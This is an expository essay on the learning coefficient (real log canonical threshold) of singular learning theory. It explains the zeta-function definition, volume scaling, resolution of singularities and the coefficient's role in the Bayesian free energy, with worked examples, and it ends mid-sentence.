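# Volume scaling, free energy and parameter counting as informal readings of the learning coefficient

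## What is the learning coefficient, and what do people say in its place?

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a positive number that measures how complex a statistical model is for Bayesian learning. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s for singular models, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. λ is half the number of parameters in classical statistical models and usually less than that in singular ones, where it replaces the parameter count in describing how fast a Bayesian learner's prediction error falls. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) states the theorem that the expected error falls like λ/n as the number n of samples grows.

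Algebraic geometers call the learning coefficient the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and the literature uses both names. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai (2019) traces its use in statistics to a series of papers by Watanabe that began in 1999. Understanding the definition requires some complex analysis and algebraic geometry, so most people who use the number today first learned about it through a substitute, such as a rate at which volumes shrink or an effective number of parameters.

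### Models, losses and two pictures

A model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. For a neural network, w is the list of weights. The parameters range over a closed and bounded region W. The data come from an unknown true distribution q(x). A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters chosen before seeing the data. After n independent samples X1, …, Xn, the learner updates the prior to the posterior, whose density at w is proportional to φ(w) · p(X1|w) ⋯ p(Xn|w). Relative to the prior, the posterior puts more density on parameters that gave the data a high probability.

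The sample loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(Xi|w) over the n samples, so the product above equals exp(−n L_n(w)). The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) for x drawn from q. Machine learning practitioners would call L_n the training loss and L its infinite-data limit. Mean squared error and cross-entropy are both instances. Subtracting the minimum of L gives the excess loss K(w), which is zero at the best parameters and positive elsewhere. When the model can represent q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the model, the integral of q(x) log(q(x)/p(x|w)). The optimal set W0 contains every w with K(w) = 0.

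Two small models show that the optimal parameters can form a single point or a larger set. In the first, x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean w, and the true mean is zero. Then K(w) = w²/2, which has its only minimum at w = 0. In the second, the mean is a product ab of two parameters, and the true mean is again zero. Now K(a,b) = a²b²/2, which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the optimal set consists of both coordinate axes. The product is a very simplified version of a two-layer network, where one weight multiplies the output of another. The factor ½ doesn't affect anything below, so we can use K = w² and K = a²b². *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same two models to introduce the subject to mathematicians.

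The first model is regular and the second is singular. A regular model meets two conditions. Different parameters always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the distribution changes as w moves in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. The product model fails both conditions, since moving along a curve ab = constant leaves the distribution as it was. (Usage varies a little. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a truth regular or singular *for* a model, depending on whether L has a single minimum with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives.)

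Singular models are common. Watanabe's 2006 list includes neural networks, Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave the podcast host Filan one reason that networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and copy positive input, are singular. If you scale up the weights going into a unit and scale down the weights coming out by the same factor, the network computes the same function. Murfet called this kind of symmetry boring, and said the theory is useful because different regions of parameter space are degenerate in different ways.

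Classical large-sample theory approximates K near its minimum by a quadratic function, which leads to Gaussian integrals. At the origin of the product model, the quadratic approximation to a²b² is zero everywhere, so it does not give a Gaussian integral.

### The definition

Watanabe's definition goes through a function of a complex variable z, the zeta function of K and the prior:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

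The integral converges when z has positive real part. When z is negative, the integrand grows without bound near the optimal set, and whether the integral still converges depends on how much prior probability lies where K is small. As z decreases from zero, the integral converges until z reaches −λ and diverges from there on.

The precise definition requires extending ζ beyond the region where the integral converges. In his 2024 review, Watanabe credits the function to Gel'fand and notes that it has a unique extension to the whole complex plane, analytic except at poles, which all lie on the negative real axis. The learning coefficient λ is minus the largest pole, and the multiplicity m is the order of that pole, meaning that ζ grows like 1/(z+λ)^m near −λ.

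Both pictures can be worked out by hand. With K = w² and a uniform prior on [−1,1],

ζ(z) = ½ ∫ |w|^(2z) dw = 1/(2z+1),

which has one pole, at z = −½, of order 1. So λ = ½ and m = 1. With K = a²b² and a uniform prior on the square, the integral splits into two copies of the one just done, and ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1)². The pole is in the same place but has order 2, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. The product model has two parameters and the learning coefficient of a model with one.

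### What Hironaka's theorem supplies

Those integrals were easy because K was a product of powers of separate coordinates. Even the ordinary two-parameter bowl, K = a² + b², does not have that form, but in polar coordinates it does. K becomes r², the area element becomes r dr dθ, and the radial integral of r^(2z+1) is proportional to 1/(2z+2). The pole is at z = −1, so λ = 1, as expected for a regular model with d = 2. Without the extra factor r from the area element, λ would have come out as ½.

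Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of variables of this kind always exists, provided K is real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The new coordinates u live on a curved space that finitely many coordinate patches cover, and a map w = g(u) leads back to the original parameters. Away from the optimal set the map is one-to-one. On the optimal set it may collapse whole curves or surfaces to a point, as polar coordinates collapse the circle r = 0. In each patch K takes what geometers call normal crossing form:

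K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u1^h1 ⋯ ud^hd|,

where |g′(u)| is the stretching factor of the change of variables, b(u) is positive, and the k's and h's are whole numbers, zero included. The zeta function then breaks up into one-variable integrals of u^(2kz+h), each of which contributes a factor 1/(2kz+h+1) with a pole at −(h+1)/(2k). The largest pole wins, and so

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

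with the minimum running over all coordinates that have k_j > 0, in all patches. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that reach the minimum together. For the bowl, k = 1 and h = 1 for the radius, which gives 1. For a²b², no change of variables is needed, both coordinates give ½, and m = 2.

The k's and h's in the formula are whole numbers, so λ is a positive rational number. Every resolution of K gives the same λ, because the zeta function does not depend on which resolution is used. Watanabe also lists rules for combining functions of separate parameters. If K is the sum of two such functions, their coefficients add, and if K is their product, λ is the smaller of the two coefficients. The bowl is the simplest example of a sum, and the cross is the simplest example of a product.

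The prior φ also enters the formula, through the h's. It contributes nothing if it is positive on the optimal set, but it can raise λ if it vanishes there. For example, Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice built from the Fisher information, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 even in a singular model.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a finite sequence of standard steps, called blow-ups, will produce a resolution, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes the explicit computation as "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". Researchers have exact values for particular families, including matrix factorisations, some mixture models and deep linear networks (networks without any nonlinearity), but not for any large language model.

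Conventions in the research literature can also differ by a factor of two. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) uses the exponent −s/2 in the zeta function where Watanabe uses z, so its threshold is 2λ, twice the learning coefficient.

### One number for the model, one for each minimum

The λ defined so far is global, since it takes in the whole parameter region. Restricting the integral to a small neighbourhood of a single point P of the optimal set gives a local value λ(P). Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones for any compact region. This holds because cutting the region into pieces writes ζ as a sum of positive contributions, so no cancellation can remove the rightmost pole, which comes from the most degenerate piece.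 Lin adds that at points on the boundary of the region, the local value can depend on the inequalities that define the region.

The mathematician Liam Carroll gives a one-parameter example, K(w) = (w+1)²w⁴. This function behaves like a square near w = −1, where the local coefficient is ½, and like a fourth power near w = 0, where the local coefficient is ¼. Both points fit the truth perfectly, but the global coefficient is ¼, which describes only the point w = 0.

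Deep learning needs the local version because training produces one set of weights without exploring the rest of the region. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define a coefficient λ(w*) at any local minimum w* of the population loss. They take a closed ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w*, and replace K(w) with K(w) − K(w*) in the zeta function. This is more general than taking λ(P) at a point of the optimal set, because w* may fit the truth worse than some distant minimum. Such a w* still has a local learning coefficient, but that coefficient does not affect the global λ. A learning coefficient quoted for a trained network is nearly always an estimate of λ(w*).

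### The readings in circulation

Hardly anyone outside the specialist literature explains λ by way of poles. Four descriptions do most of the work.

The most common informal reading treats the learning coefficient λ as a volume scaling exponent. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters with K(w) at most ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so Lau and colleagues call the local coefficient "the (asymptotic) volume scaling exponent near a minimum". For K = w², the near-optimal parameters form an interval of length 2√ε, so the exponent is ½, which matches the value given by the pole.

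A second description comes from model selection. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the n samples. For large n, it is approximately a term proportional to n plus λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues describe their local learning coefficient as "a coefficient in the asymptotic expansion of the local free energy". In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which matches the parameter penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

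In the regular case λ is d/2, so people readily treat 2λ as a parameter count. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, calls λ itself "the correct measure of effective dimensionality", though taken literally the effective dimension would be 2λ. Murfet told Filan that if the loss near a point looks like a sum of eight squares, the local coefficient is 8/2, but he added at once, "That's not how it's defined".

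The loosest description is "basin broadness", the idea that a good minimum sits in a wide valley. Lau and colleagues present their coefficient as "a singularity-aware version of basin broadness measures", and tutorials on estimating it introduce it with the same phrase.

These four readings are not equally rigorous. Theorems with explicit hypotheses support the volume exponent and the log n coefficient. The parameter count is a theorem in regular models and an analogy elsewhere. Basin broadness is a comparison with an older family of measures, and it doesn't give a number until someone defines "broad".

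### How a theorem became the definition

Watanabe himself derives the volume law rather than starting from it. His 2006 summary defines λ by the zeta function, states the theorems on free energy and prediction error, and mentions resolution of singularities at the end as the way to calculate λ. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) starts from Hironaka's theorem and the formula with the h's and k's, and also derives the behaviour of the volume. In his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which most later authors cite, the volume law is Theorem 7.1.

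The order of presentation changed with the effort to bring the theory to people who work on neural networks. Carroll had written a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne on phase transitions in neural networks, and Carroll's page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* records a grant for the posts that followed, under the title "Distilling Singular Learning Theory". The *Singular Learning Theory* index page on LessWrong, the forum where the posts appeared, dates the first substantive one to 16 June 2023. That post follows a 2022 article by Susan Wei, Murfet and colleagues, *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, in introducing λ as a volume exponent, and it leaves the zeta function to an appendix. Carroll writes there that the result is "presented in the reverse order to how Watanabe originally defines the RLCT".

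Later texts kept the new order. Lau and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) make the volume law their Definition 1 and again put the zeta function in an appendix. In his September 2026 survey, Levine writes, "That invariant is defined by volume growth". He introduces the real log canonical threshold and Hironaka's theorem only afterwards, as one of two ways to compute λ, the other being sampling. A mathematician who read only Levine would not learn that the zeta function was ever involved. Specialists have not adopted this order, and the 2026 note on exceptional singularities still starts from the pole of the zeta function.

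The reversal is legitimate. Theorem 7.1 gives, for analytic K and a suitable prior, a volume that behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero, with the same λ and m that the zeta function yields. No other pair of numbers can describe the same function in the limit. The volume therefore determines λ and m just as the pole does, and an author may start from either end. Starting from the volume has a real advantage for teaching, because it shows straight away why a Bayesian should care: λ governs how much of the prior survives as the demand for accuracy tightens. Watanabe himself writes in 2022 that this volume determines the accuracy of Bayesian statistics.

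Still, these informal readings leave some things out, most importantly that the exponent need not exist. Lau and colleagues begin their definition with "There exists a unique rational number", a claim that relies on a deep theorem and can fail when K is not analytic. For example, the function K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0, is smooth and has a single minimum, but no power series describes it there. With a uniform prior on [−1,1], its near-optimal volume is 1/√(log 1/ε), which falls only from 0.33 to 0.23 as ε goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. The volume shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so it has no positive scaling exponent.

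The logarithm is also missing from the general law in Carroll's post, which is cε^λ plus smaller terms. Yet one of the post's examples is the cross K = ½w1²w2², where m = 2 and the volume is of order √ε · log(1/ε). The limit Carroll uses to extract λ from ratios of volumes still gives the right λ. But fitting a straight line to log V against log ε gives the wrong slope for the cross at every finite tolerance.

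More generally, the phrase "volume scaling exponent" can mislead because it sounds like something measured at a particular ε, which "pole of a zeta function" does not. Lau and colleagues are careful about this in their appendix on changes of coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies V(ε) by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so the limiting exponent is unchanged. But the volume at any fixed ε can change, and so can a slope taken between two fixed tolerances.

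## Why does the volume of near-optimal parameters follow a power law?

The limiting exponent survives a change of coordinates, but that only helps if the limit exists, and nothing in the definition of V(ε) guarantees one. V(ε) has to shrink as the tolerance ε shrinks. It could do so in fits and starts, or more slowly than every power of ε. Watanabe's volume law excludes both. For a real analytic K and a smooth prior that is positive on the optimal set, it gives

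V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The constant c is positive, and m is at most the number of parameters d. When m = 1, as Lau and colleagues put it, multiplying a small tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by about a^λ.

The examples below use ordinary length and area instead of prior volume. A uniform prior on [−1,1]^d would divide every result by 2^d, which changes only c.

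### Volumes by hand

For K = w² in one dimension, the near-optimal parameters form an interval of length V(ε) = 2√ε, so λ = ½. For K = w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, and the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

The next example is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, K = c1w1² + ⋯ + cdwd² with positive coefficients. The near-optimal set is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(ε/cj). Its volume is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball times ε^(d/2)/√(c1⋯cd). So λ = d/2, and the curvatures affect only the constant. With d = 2 and both coefficients equal to 1, the set is a disc and V(ε) = πε.

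Lau and colleagues illustrate their definition with K = w1²w2⁴, whose volume they give as proportional to ε^(1/4). On the square [−1,1]² we can find the area exactly. Write s = √ε. The condition K ≤ ε becomes |w1| ≤ s/w2², which restricts w1 only where |w2| is larger than √s. The four quadrants contribute equally, so

V(ε) = 4 [√s + ∫ s/y² dy] = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2),

with the integral running from √s to 1. The first term dominates for small ε, and λ = ¼ with m = 1.

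The cross K = a²b² on the same square works the same way, except that the condition is now |a| ≤ s/|b|:

V(ε) = 4 [s + ∫ s/x dx] = 4s(1 + log 1/s) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε),

with the integral running from s to 1. The dominant term is 2√ε log(1/ε), in agreement with the order of magnitude that Levine quotes, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm matters in practice. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the cross has a near-optimal area of about 0.0041, while K = a² on the same square, with the same λ, has 0.0004.

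The cross has a logarithm and w1²w2⁴ has none because their near-optimal areas are distributed differently across distances from the origin. For the cross, we can divide the positive a-axis into octaves, from 1 down to ½, from ½ down to ¼, and so on. At distance x from the origin, the near-optimal strip along the axis is about s/x wide, and the octave there is about x long. Every octave therefore contributes the same area, and the number of octaves between 1 and s is proportional to log(1/s). For w1²w2⁴, the width at height y is s/y², so the contribution doubles from each octave to the next as y falls. The last octave supplies about half of the total, however many came before it, so the total has no logarithmic factor.

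So a logarithm appears only when coordinates tie. Three coordinates tie when K = a²b²c² on the cube [−1,1]³. The volume is then 8s(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2), where ℓ = log(1/s), and m = 3.

### From volume to pole and back

None of these calculations used the zeta function. The link is short. The integrand K(w)^z depends on w only through the value t = K(w). We can therefore first collect all the parameters whose K lies between t and t + dt, which have volume dV(t), and then integrate over t:

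ζ(z) = ∫ t^z dV(t).

Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, calls this a Mellin–Stieltjes transform and credits Atiyah, Varchenko and Igusa with the classical theory connecting it to volumes. For K = w² we have V(t) = 2√t, so dV = t^(−1/2) dt. Integrating t^(z−1/2) from 0 to 1 then gives 1/(z + ½) = 2/(2z + 1). Integrating |w|^(2z) over [−1,1] gives the same answer.

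In general, a volume term c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1) produces a pole at −λ whose leading part is cλ(m−1)!/(z+λ)^m. The substitution t = e^(−x) shows this by turning the integral into a standard factorial integral. The exponent λ determines the pole's position, and the logarithm's power, m−1, determines its order, m.

| K | Region | V(ε) | ζ(z) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | [−1,1] | 2√ε | 2/(2z+1) | ½ | 1 |
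| w⁴ | [−1,1] | 2ε^(1/4) | 2/(4z+1) | ¼ | 1 |
| w1² + w2² | unit disc | πε | π/(z+1) | 1 | 1 |
| w1²w2⁴ | [−1,1]² | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 4/((4z+1)(2z+1)) | ¼ | 1 |
| a²b² | [−1,1]² | 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 4/(2z+1)² | ½ | 2 |

The zeta function of w1²w2⁴ has two poles, at −¼ and −½, and the volume has a matching term for each. The learning coefficient depends only on the pole at −¼. For functions of complex variables, Grulha proves that one can recover all the poles, with their orders and coefficients, recursively from the expansion of the volume.

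Inferring the volume's power law from the pole also requires knowing that no other poles have the same real part. For example, some continuous K on [−1,1] has the increasing volume function V(t) = √t (2 + 0.2 sin(log t)). Its zeta function has a simple pole at −½, as for w², but V(t)/√t keeps oscillating between 1.8 and 2.2 as t → 0 instead of approaching a constant c. The oscillation comes from two more poles at −½ ± i.

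Analytic functions can't do this, because the poles of their zeta functions are all real. This result predates its use in statistics. Kamimoto and Nose (2018), in *Non-polar singularities of local zeta functions in some smooth case*, recount that I. M. Gel'fand conjectured in 1954 that the zeta function of a polynomial extends to the whole complex plane with only poles as singularities. Bernstein and S. I. Gel'fand, and independently Atiyah, proved it around 1970 for all real analytic functions. They also showed that the poles are negative rational numbers in finitely many arithmetic progressions.

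### What a blow-up does to a volume

Their proofs used Hironaka's theorem, which reduces every case to powers of separate coordinates. For a single power the volume is again a one-line integral, but it has to allow for a weight. If K = u^(2k) and the volume element carries a factor |u|^h, then integrating |u|^h over |u| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)) gives

(2/(h+1)) · ε^((h+1)/(2k)).

This gives the fraction (h+1)/(2k) in the formula for λ. A weight can come from a prior density that vanishes at the optimum, but more often it comes from the change of variables.

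The bowl K = w1² + w2² shows how. Polar coordinates gave its λ earlier, and a blow-up does the same job with polynomials. Substitute w1 = u and w2 = uv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. Then

K = u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|.

In the patch where |v| ≤ 1, the factor 1 + v² stays between 1 and 2, so it does not affect the exponent. That leaves k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1.

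We can compute the disc's area using this substitution. The patch |v| ≤ 1 covers the points with |w2| ≤ |w1|. For a fixed slope v, u ranges between ±√(ε/(1+v²)), and integrating |u| over that range gives ε/(1+v²). Integrating this over v from −1 to 1 gives πε/2. A second patch, with w1 and w2 exchanged, covers the other half of the disc, so the total area is πε.

Without the factor |u|, the integral would be of order √ε, with exponent ½. It would then give the area of the near-optimal region in the (u,v)-plane, not in the original parameters. In the (u,v)-plane, the point w = 0 becomes the whole line u = 0, and the near-optimal region is a strip along that line. The Jacobian |u| corrects for the map back to the original parameters, which collapses the line to a point.

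Repeated blow-ups can produce less obvious exponents. For example, the optimal set of K = (w1² − w2³)² is a curve with a cusp at the origin. Near a smooth point of the curve, the near-optimal set is a strip and the local coefficient is ½. Near the cusp, substituting w1 = ε^(1/4)x and w2 = ε^(1/6)y turns the condition K ≤ ε into |x² − y³| ≤ 1. This describes a region of finite area, so the volume near the cusp is proportional to ε^(1/4 + 1/6) = ε^(5/12). The standard resolution takes three blow-ups. The last one introduces a coordinate u that enters K as u¹² and the Jacobian as u⁴, which gives the same exponent, (4+1)/12 = 5/12. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) uses the same kind of rescaling to get the volume exponent when K is a sum of even powers and the volume element is weighted.

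With two parameters, λ can also be found graphically, using a method that goes back to Varchenko in 1976. We plot each monomial of K as a point whose coordinates are its two exponents, add everything above and to the right of each point, and take the convex hull. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then in suitable coordinates λ = 1/δ. For the cusp, the monomials w1⁴ and w2⁶ give an edge from (4,0) to (0,6), which the diagonal meets at δ = 12/5, so λ is again 5/12.

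The Newton polygon can give the wrong λ if the coordinates are unsuitable. For K = (a−b)², the polygon has an edge from (2,0) to (0,2), so δ = 1, which would give λ = 1. But the near-optimal set is a strip around the line a = b with a width of order √ε, so λ is ½. Taking a − b as a coordinate gives the correct value. Varchenko's procedure for improving the coordinates may never finish. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* identifies the cases where it doesn't stop and treats them separately, which gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial in two variables.

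### What the theorem adds to the picture

For a general analytic K, resolution splits the volume into finitely many pieces, one for each coordinate patch. Each piece scales like the weighted volume of the region where a product of powers of the coordinates is less than ε. The piece with the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks, or, if several share that exponent, the one with the highest power of the logarithm. A smallest exponent always exists because there are finitely many pieces, each with a positive rational exponent.

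The exponent can be irrational when K is not analytic. For example, K = |w|^π is not analytic at zero, and its volume V(ε) = 2ε^(1/π) follows a power law with exponent 1/π. The power of the logarithm is one less than the number of tied coordinates, so it is an integer from 0 to d − 1.

One can also use the volume instead of the zeta function to show that λ and m do not depend on the resolution. *Divisorial persistent homology and volume asymptotics of complex pairs* (2026) argues this in the complex setting from the fact that every resolution must give the same volume.

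The argument carries over to real functions, but the real threshold, which is the one that describes volumes of real parameters, can differ from the complex one. For K = x² + y² + z², the near-optimal set is a ball and the real threshold is λ = 3/2. Over the complex numbers, the same polynomial vanishes on a cone and the threshold is 1. Aoyagi (2025) warns of this difference in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, since most of the algebraic literature concerns the complex case.

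Constant factors also don't affect the exponent, which makes λ much easier to compute. If the prior density near an optimum lies between two positive constants, then the prior volume lies between those constants times the ordinary volume, so λ and m stay the same. Aoyagi proves the result for priors this way, and smooth changes of coordinates leave the exponent unchanged for the same reason.

The same reasoning lets us replace K with a simpler function. If K lies between two positive multiples of another function, both functions have the same λ and m, because rescaling the tolerance by a constant changes only c. For example, a² + (a + b²)² lies between 0.38 and 2.62 times a² + b⁴. The region a² + b⁴ ≤ ε is about √ε wide and ε^(1/4) high, so both functions have λ = ¾. Lin uses this principle in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* to replace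 the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which contains logarithms, with a sum of squares of polynomials.

### Smooth functions without a power law

All of this depends on K being analytic, which is why the earlier example K(w) = exp(−1/w²) has no scaling exponent. Every derivative of this function is zero at the origin, so its Taylor series there is identically zero although the function is not. Mathematicians call such a function flat. Measured as plain length on [−1,1], its volume is

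V(ε) = 2/√(log 1/ε).

The slope of log V against log ε is 1/(2 log 1/ε), which drifts towards zero and never settles at a positive value.

The zeta function breaks down in the same way. For small positive z it is approximately 2 − 2√(πz), so as z approaches zero it stays finite and has a square-root singularity rather than a pole, and there is no multiplicity m. Kamimoto, Mizuno and Nose (2026), in *Analytic continuation of local zeta functions to a slit complex plane*, use exp(−1/|x|^α) as their typical flat function and point out that Hironaka's theorem does not apply to smooth functions in general. They prove that for a broad class of one-variable functions, including this one, the zeta function still extends to the complex plane with part of the negative real axis removed. This result is much weaker than the one for analytic functions because it doesn't determine the kind of singularity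 at the end of the cut.

The law can also fail more subtly. The function K = w1² + exp(−1/w2²) is again smooth with a single minimum. Its near-optimal region is about 2√ε wide in w1 and 2/√(log 1/ε) long in w2, with an area of approximately 4√ε/√(log 1/ε). This time the exponent has a limit, ½, but the logarithm is raised to the power −½, which no analytic function could produce. Kamimoto and Nose study a family of functions that includes this one, and their result shows that the zeta function grows like (2z+1)^(−1/2) as z approaches −½ from the right. A pole of order m would grow like (2z+1)^(−m) with m a whole number, so the singularity is not a pole.

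Flat losses like these are artificial, and a regression network with tanh units, Gaussian noise and bounded inputs has an analytic K. ReLU networks are a more serious concern because ReLU has a kink at zero. Aoyagi handles three-layer ReLU networks by dividing the inputs into regions by which units are active, so that the network's output in each region is a polynomial in its weights. In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll thought it likely that the theory would extend to non-analytic losses under suitable conditions. Kamimoto and Nose had already provided some support for this by finding a class of smooth functions, wider than the analytic ones, whose zeta functions still have only poles.

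## How does the volume exponent enter the free energy?

The volume law describes K, a function that no learner ever sees. A Bayesian with n samples works instead with the evidence:

Z_n = ∫ e^(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. The learning coefficient enters because the integral Z_n depends on how much prior volume lies near the optimal set.

The usual argument is short. Pick an optimal parameter w0 and take the factor e^(−n L_n(w0)) out of the integral. The rest is the integral of e^(−n(L_n(w) − L_n(w0))), and for large n the difference L_n(w) − L_n(w0) should be close to its average, K(w). A parameter with K(w) well below 1/n then gives the sample almost the same probability as w0 does, so n samples cannot tell the two apart. A parameter with K(w) well above 1/n gives the sample a much smaller probability. If we count the first kind in full and ignore the second, the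 integral is just V(1/n), and

F_n ≈ n L_n(w0) − log V(1/n) ≈ n L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c.

Levine describes the regular case, in which the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2). This ball has prior volume of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n.

The coefficient of log n is correct. However, the cut-off at 1/n is very inaccurate when λ is large, and replacing L_n by its average is hardest to justify for the parameters that contribute most to the free energy.

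### Doing the integral

We can check the cut-off by keeping the average K for now and doing the integral exactly. Grouping parameters by the value t = K(w), as for the zeta function, turns the integral of e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) into ∫ e^(−nt) dV(t). If V(t) = c t^λ, then dV = cλ t^(λ−1) dt, and substituting s = nt gives

∫ e^(−nt) dV(t) = cλ n^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) ds = c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, so Γ(λ+1) = λ! when λ is a whole number. V(t) stops growing at some point, but the integral can still run to infinity because values of t above any fixed level contribute an exponentially small amount.

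The heuristic gives V(1/n) = c n^(−λ), which has the right power of n but lacks the factor Γ(λ+1). For λ = ½ the factor is 0.89 and hardly matters. For K = ½|w|² in d = 20 dimensions, λ is 10 and the exact integral is (2π/n)^10. The near-optimal set is a ball of radius √(2/n) with volume (2π/n)^10 / 10!, so V(1/n) is too small by a factor of 10! = 3,628,800.

That factor corresponds to an error of 15.1 in the free energy. At n = 10⁶, λ log n is 138, so the error is noticeable but not dominant. It stays at 15.1 as n grows, so the heuristic still gives the right coefficient of log n.

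The logarithm in the volume law survives the integration too. For the cross K = a²b² on the square [−1,1]², differentiating the exact area gives dV = t^(−1/2) log(1/t) dt, and

∫ e^(−nt) dV(t) ≈ √(π/n) · (log n + 1.96).

Minus the logarithm of this is ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) − ½ log π. The difference between log(log n + 1.96) and log log n vanishes as n grows, as it should for λ = ½ and m = 2. The log log n term isn't negligible in practice, since at n = 10⁶ it is 2.6 and ½ log n is 6.9.

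### The tolerance that matters is λ/n

The factorial is missing because most of the integral comes from parameters with K well above 1/n. Each contributes less than a parameter with K below 1/n, but there are far more of them.

For any tolerance ε, the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε each contribute at least e^(−nε), so the whole integral is at least e^(−nε) V(ε). Taking minus the logarithm gives an upper bound,

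−log ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ≤ nε − log V(ε),

which holds for every ε. The heuristic chose ε = 1/n, but we are free to choose the ε that makes the bound tightest. With V(ε) = c ε^λ, the derivative of the right-hand side is n − λ/ε, which is zero at

ε = λ/n.

The first term, nε, is the cost of accepting a worse fit, and the second, −log V(ε), is the cost of hitting a small target. A larger λ makes small targets more expensive, so it pays to accept a worse fit. (If V also has a logarithmic factor, the best ε is slightly smaller.)

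At this tolerance the bound is λ log n − λ log λ + λ − log c. By Stirling's approximation, this exceeds the exact value by about ½ log(2πλ). In the 20-dimensional example the error falls from 15.1 to 2.1, which after exponentiating is a fall from a factor of 3.6 million to a factor of 8.

If parameters have density proportional to e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) and volume follows a pure power law, nK has a gamma distribution with mean λ and standard deviation √λ. In 20 dimensions, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, and the probability that K is below 1/n is only about one in nine million.

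The difference becomes extreme at the scale of neural networks. Suppose that λ = 10⁶ and n = 10⁷. The relevant tolerance is then 0.1, with a spread of 0.0001 around it, rather than 1/n = 10⁻⁷. The term λ log n is 16.1 million, but log Γ(λ+1), which the asymptotic formula treats as a constant, is 12.8 million and has the opposite sign, so it cancels about four fifths of λ log n. This calculation also assumes that V still follows its limiting power law at a tolerance as large as 0.1, which no theorem guarantees.

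### The noise that the heuristic leaves out

So far every integral has used K, an average over infinitely many samples. The actual evidence contains the random function K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0). Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give the integral of e^(−nL(w)) as an equivalent way to characterise λ and m, and say in a footnote that they replaced L_n with L "for convenience of exposition". They add that the leading terms don't change, which is true under Watanabe's conditions but takes considerable work to prove.

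Let f(x,w) = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) be the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation. Then nK_n(w) is the sum of f over the n samples, and its mean is nK(w). If the model can represent the truth, the average of e^(−f) is 1, because it is the integral of p(x|w). K is therefore the average of f + e^(−f) − 1. When f is small, this expression is approximately f²/2, so the average of f² is about 2K and nK_n has a standard deviation of about √(2nK).

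At K = 100/n the signal is 100 and the noise is 14, so using the average is reasonable. At K = 1/n, where the heuristic separates distinguishable from indistinguishable parameters, the signal is 1 and the noise is 1.4, so K_n may not be positive.

Averaging the evidence over possible samples doesn't help. For every w the average of e^(−nK_n(w)) is exactly 1, for the same reason as before, so the average of the whole integral is 1 for every n and shows no trace of n^(−λ). A few rare samples with enormous evidence account for this. The free energy avoids the problem because it takes the logarithm first, and then Jensen's inequality gives a bound in one direction:

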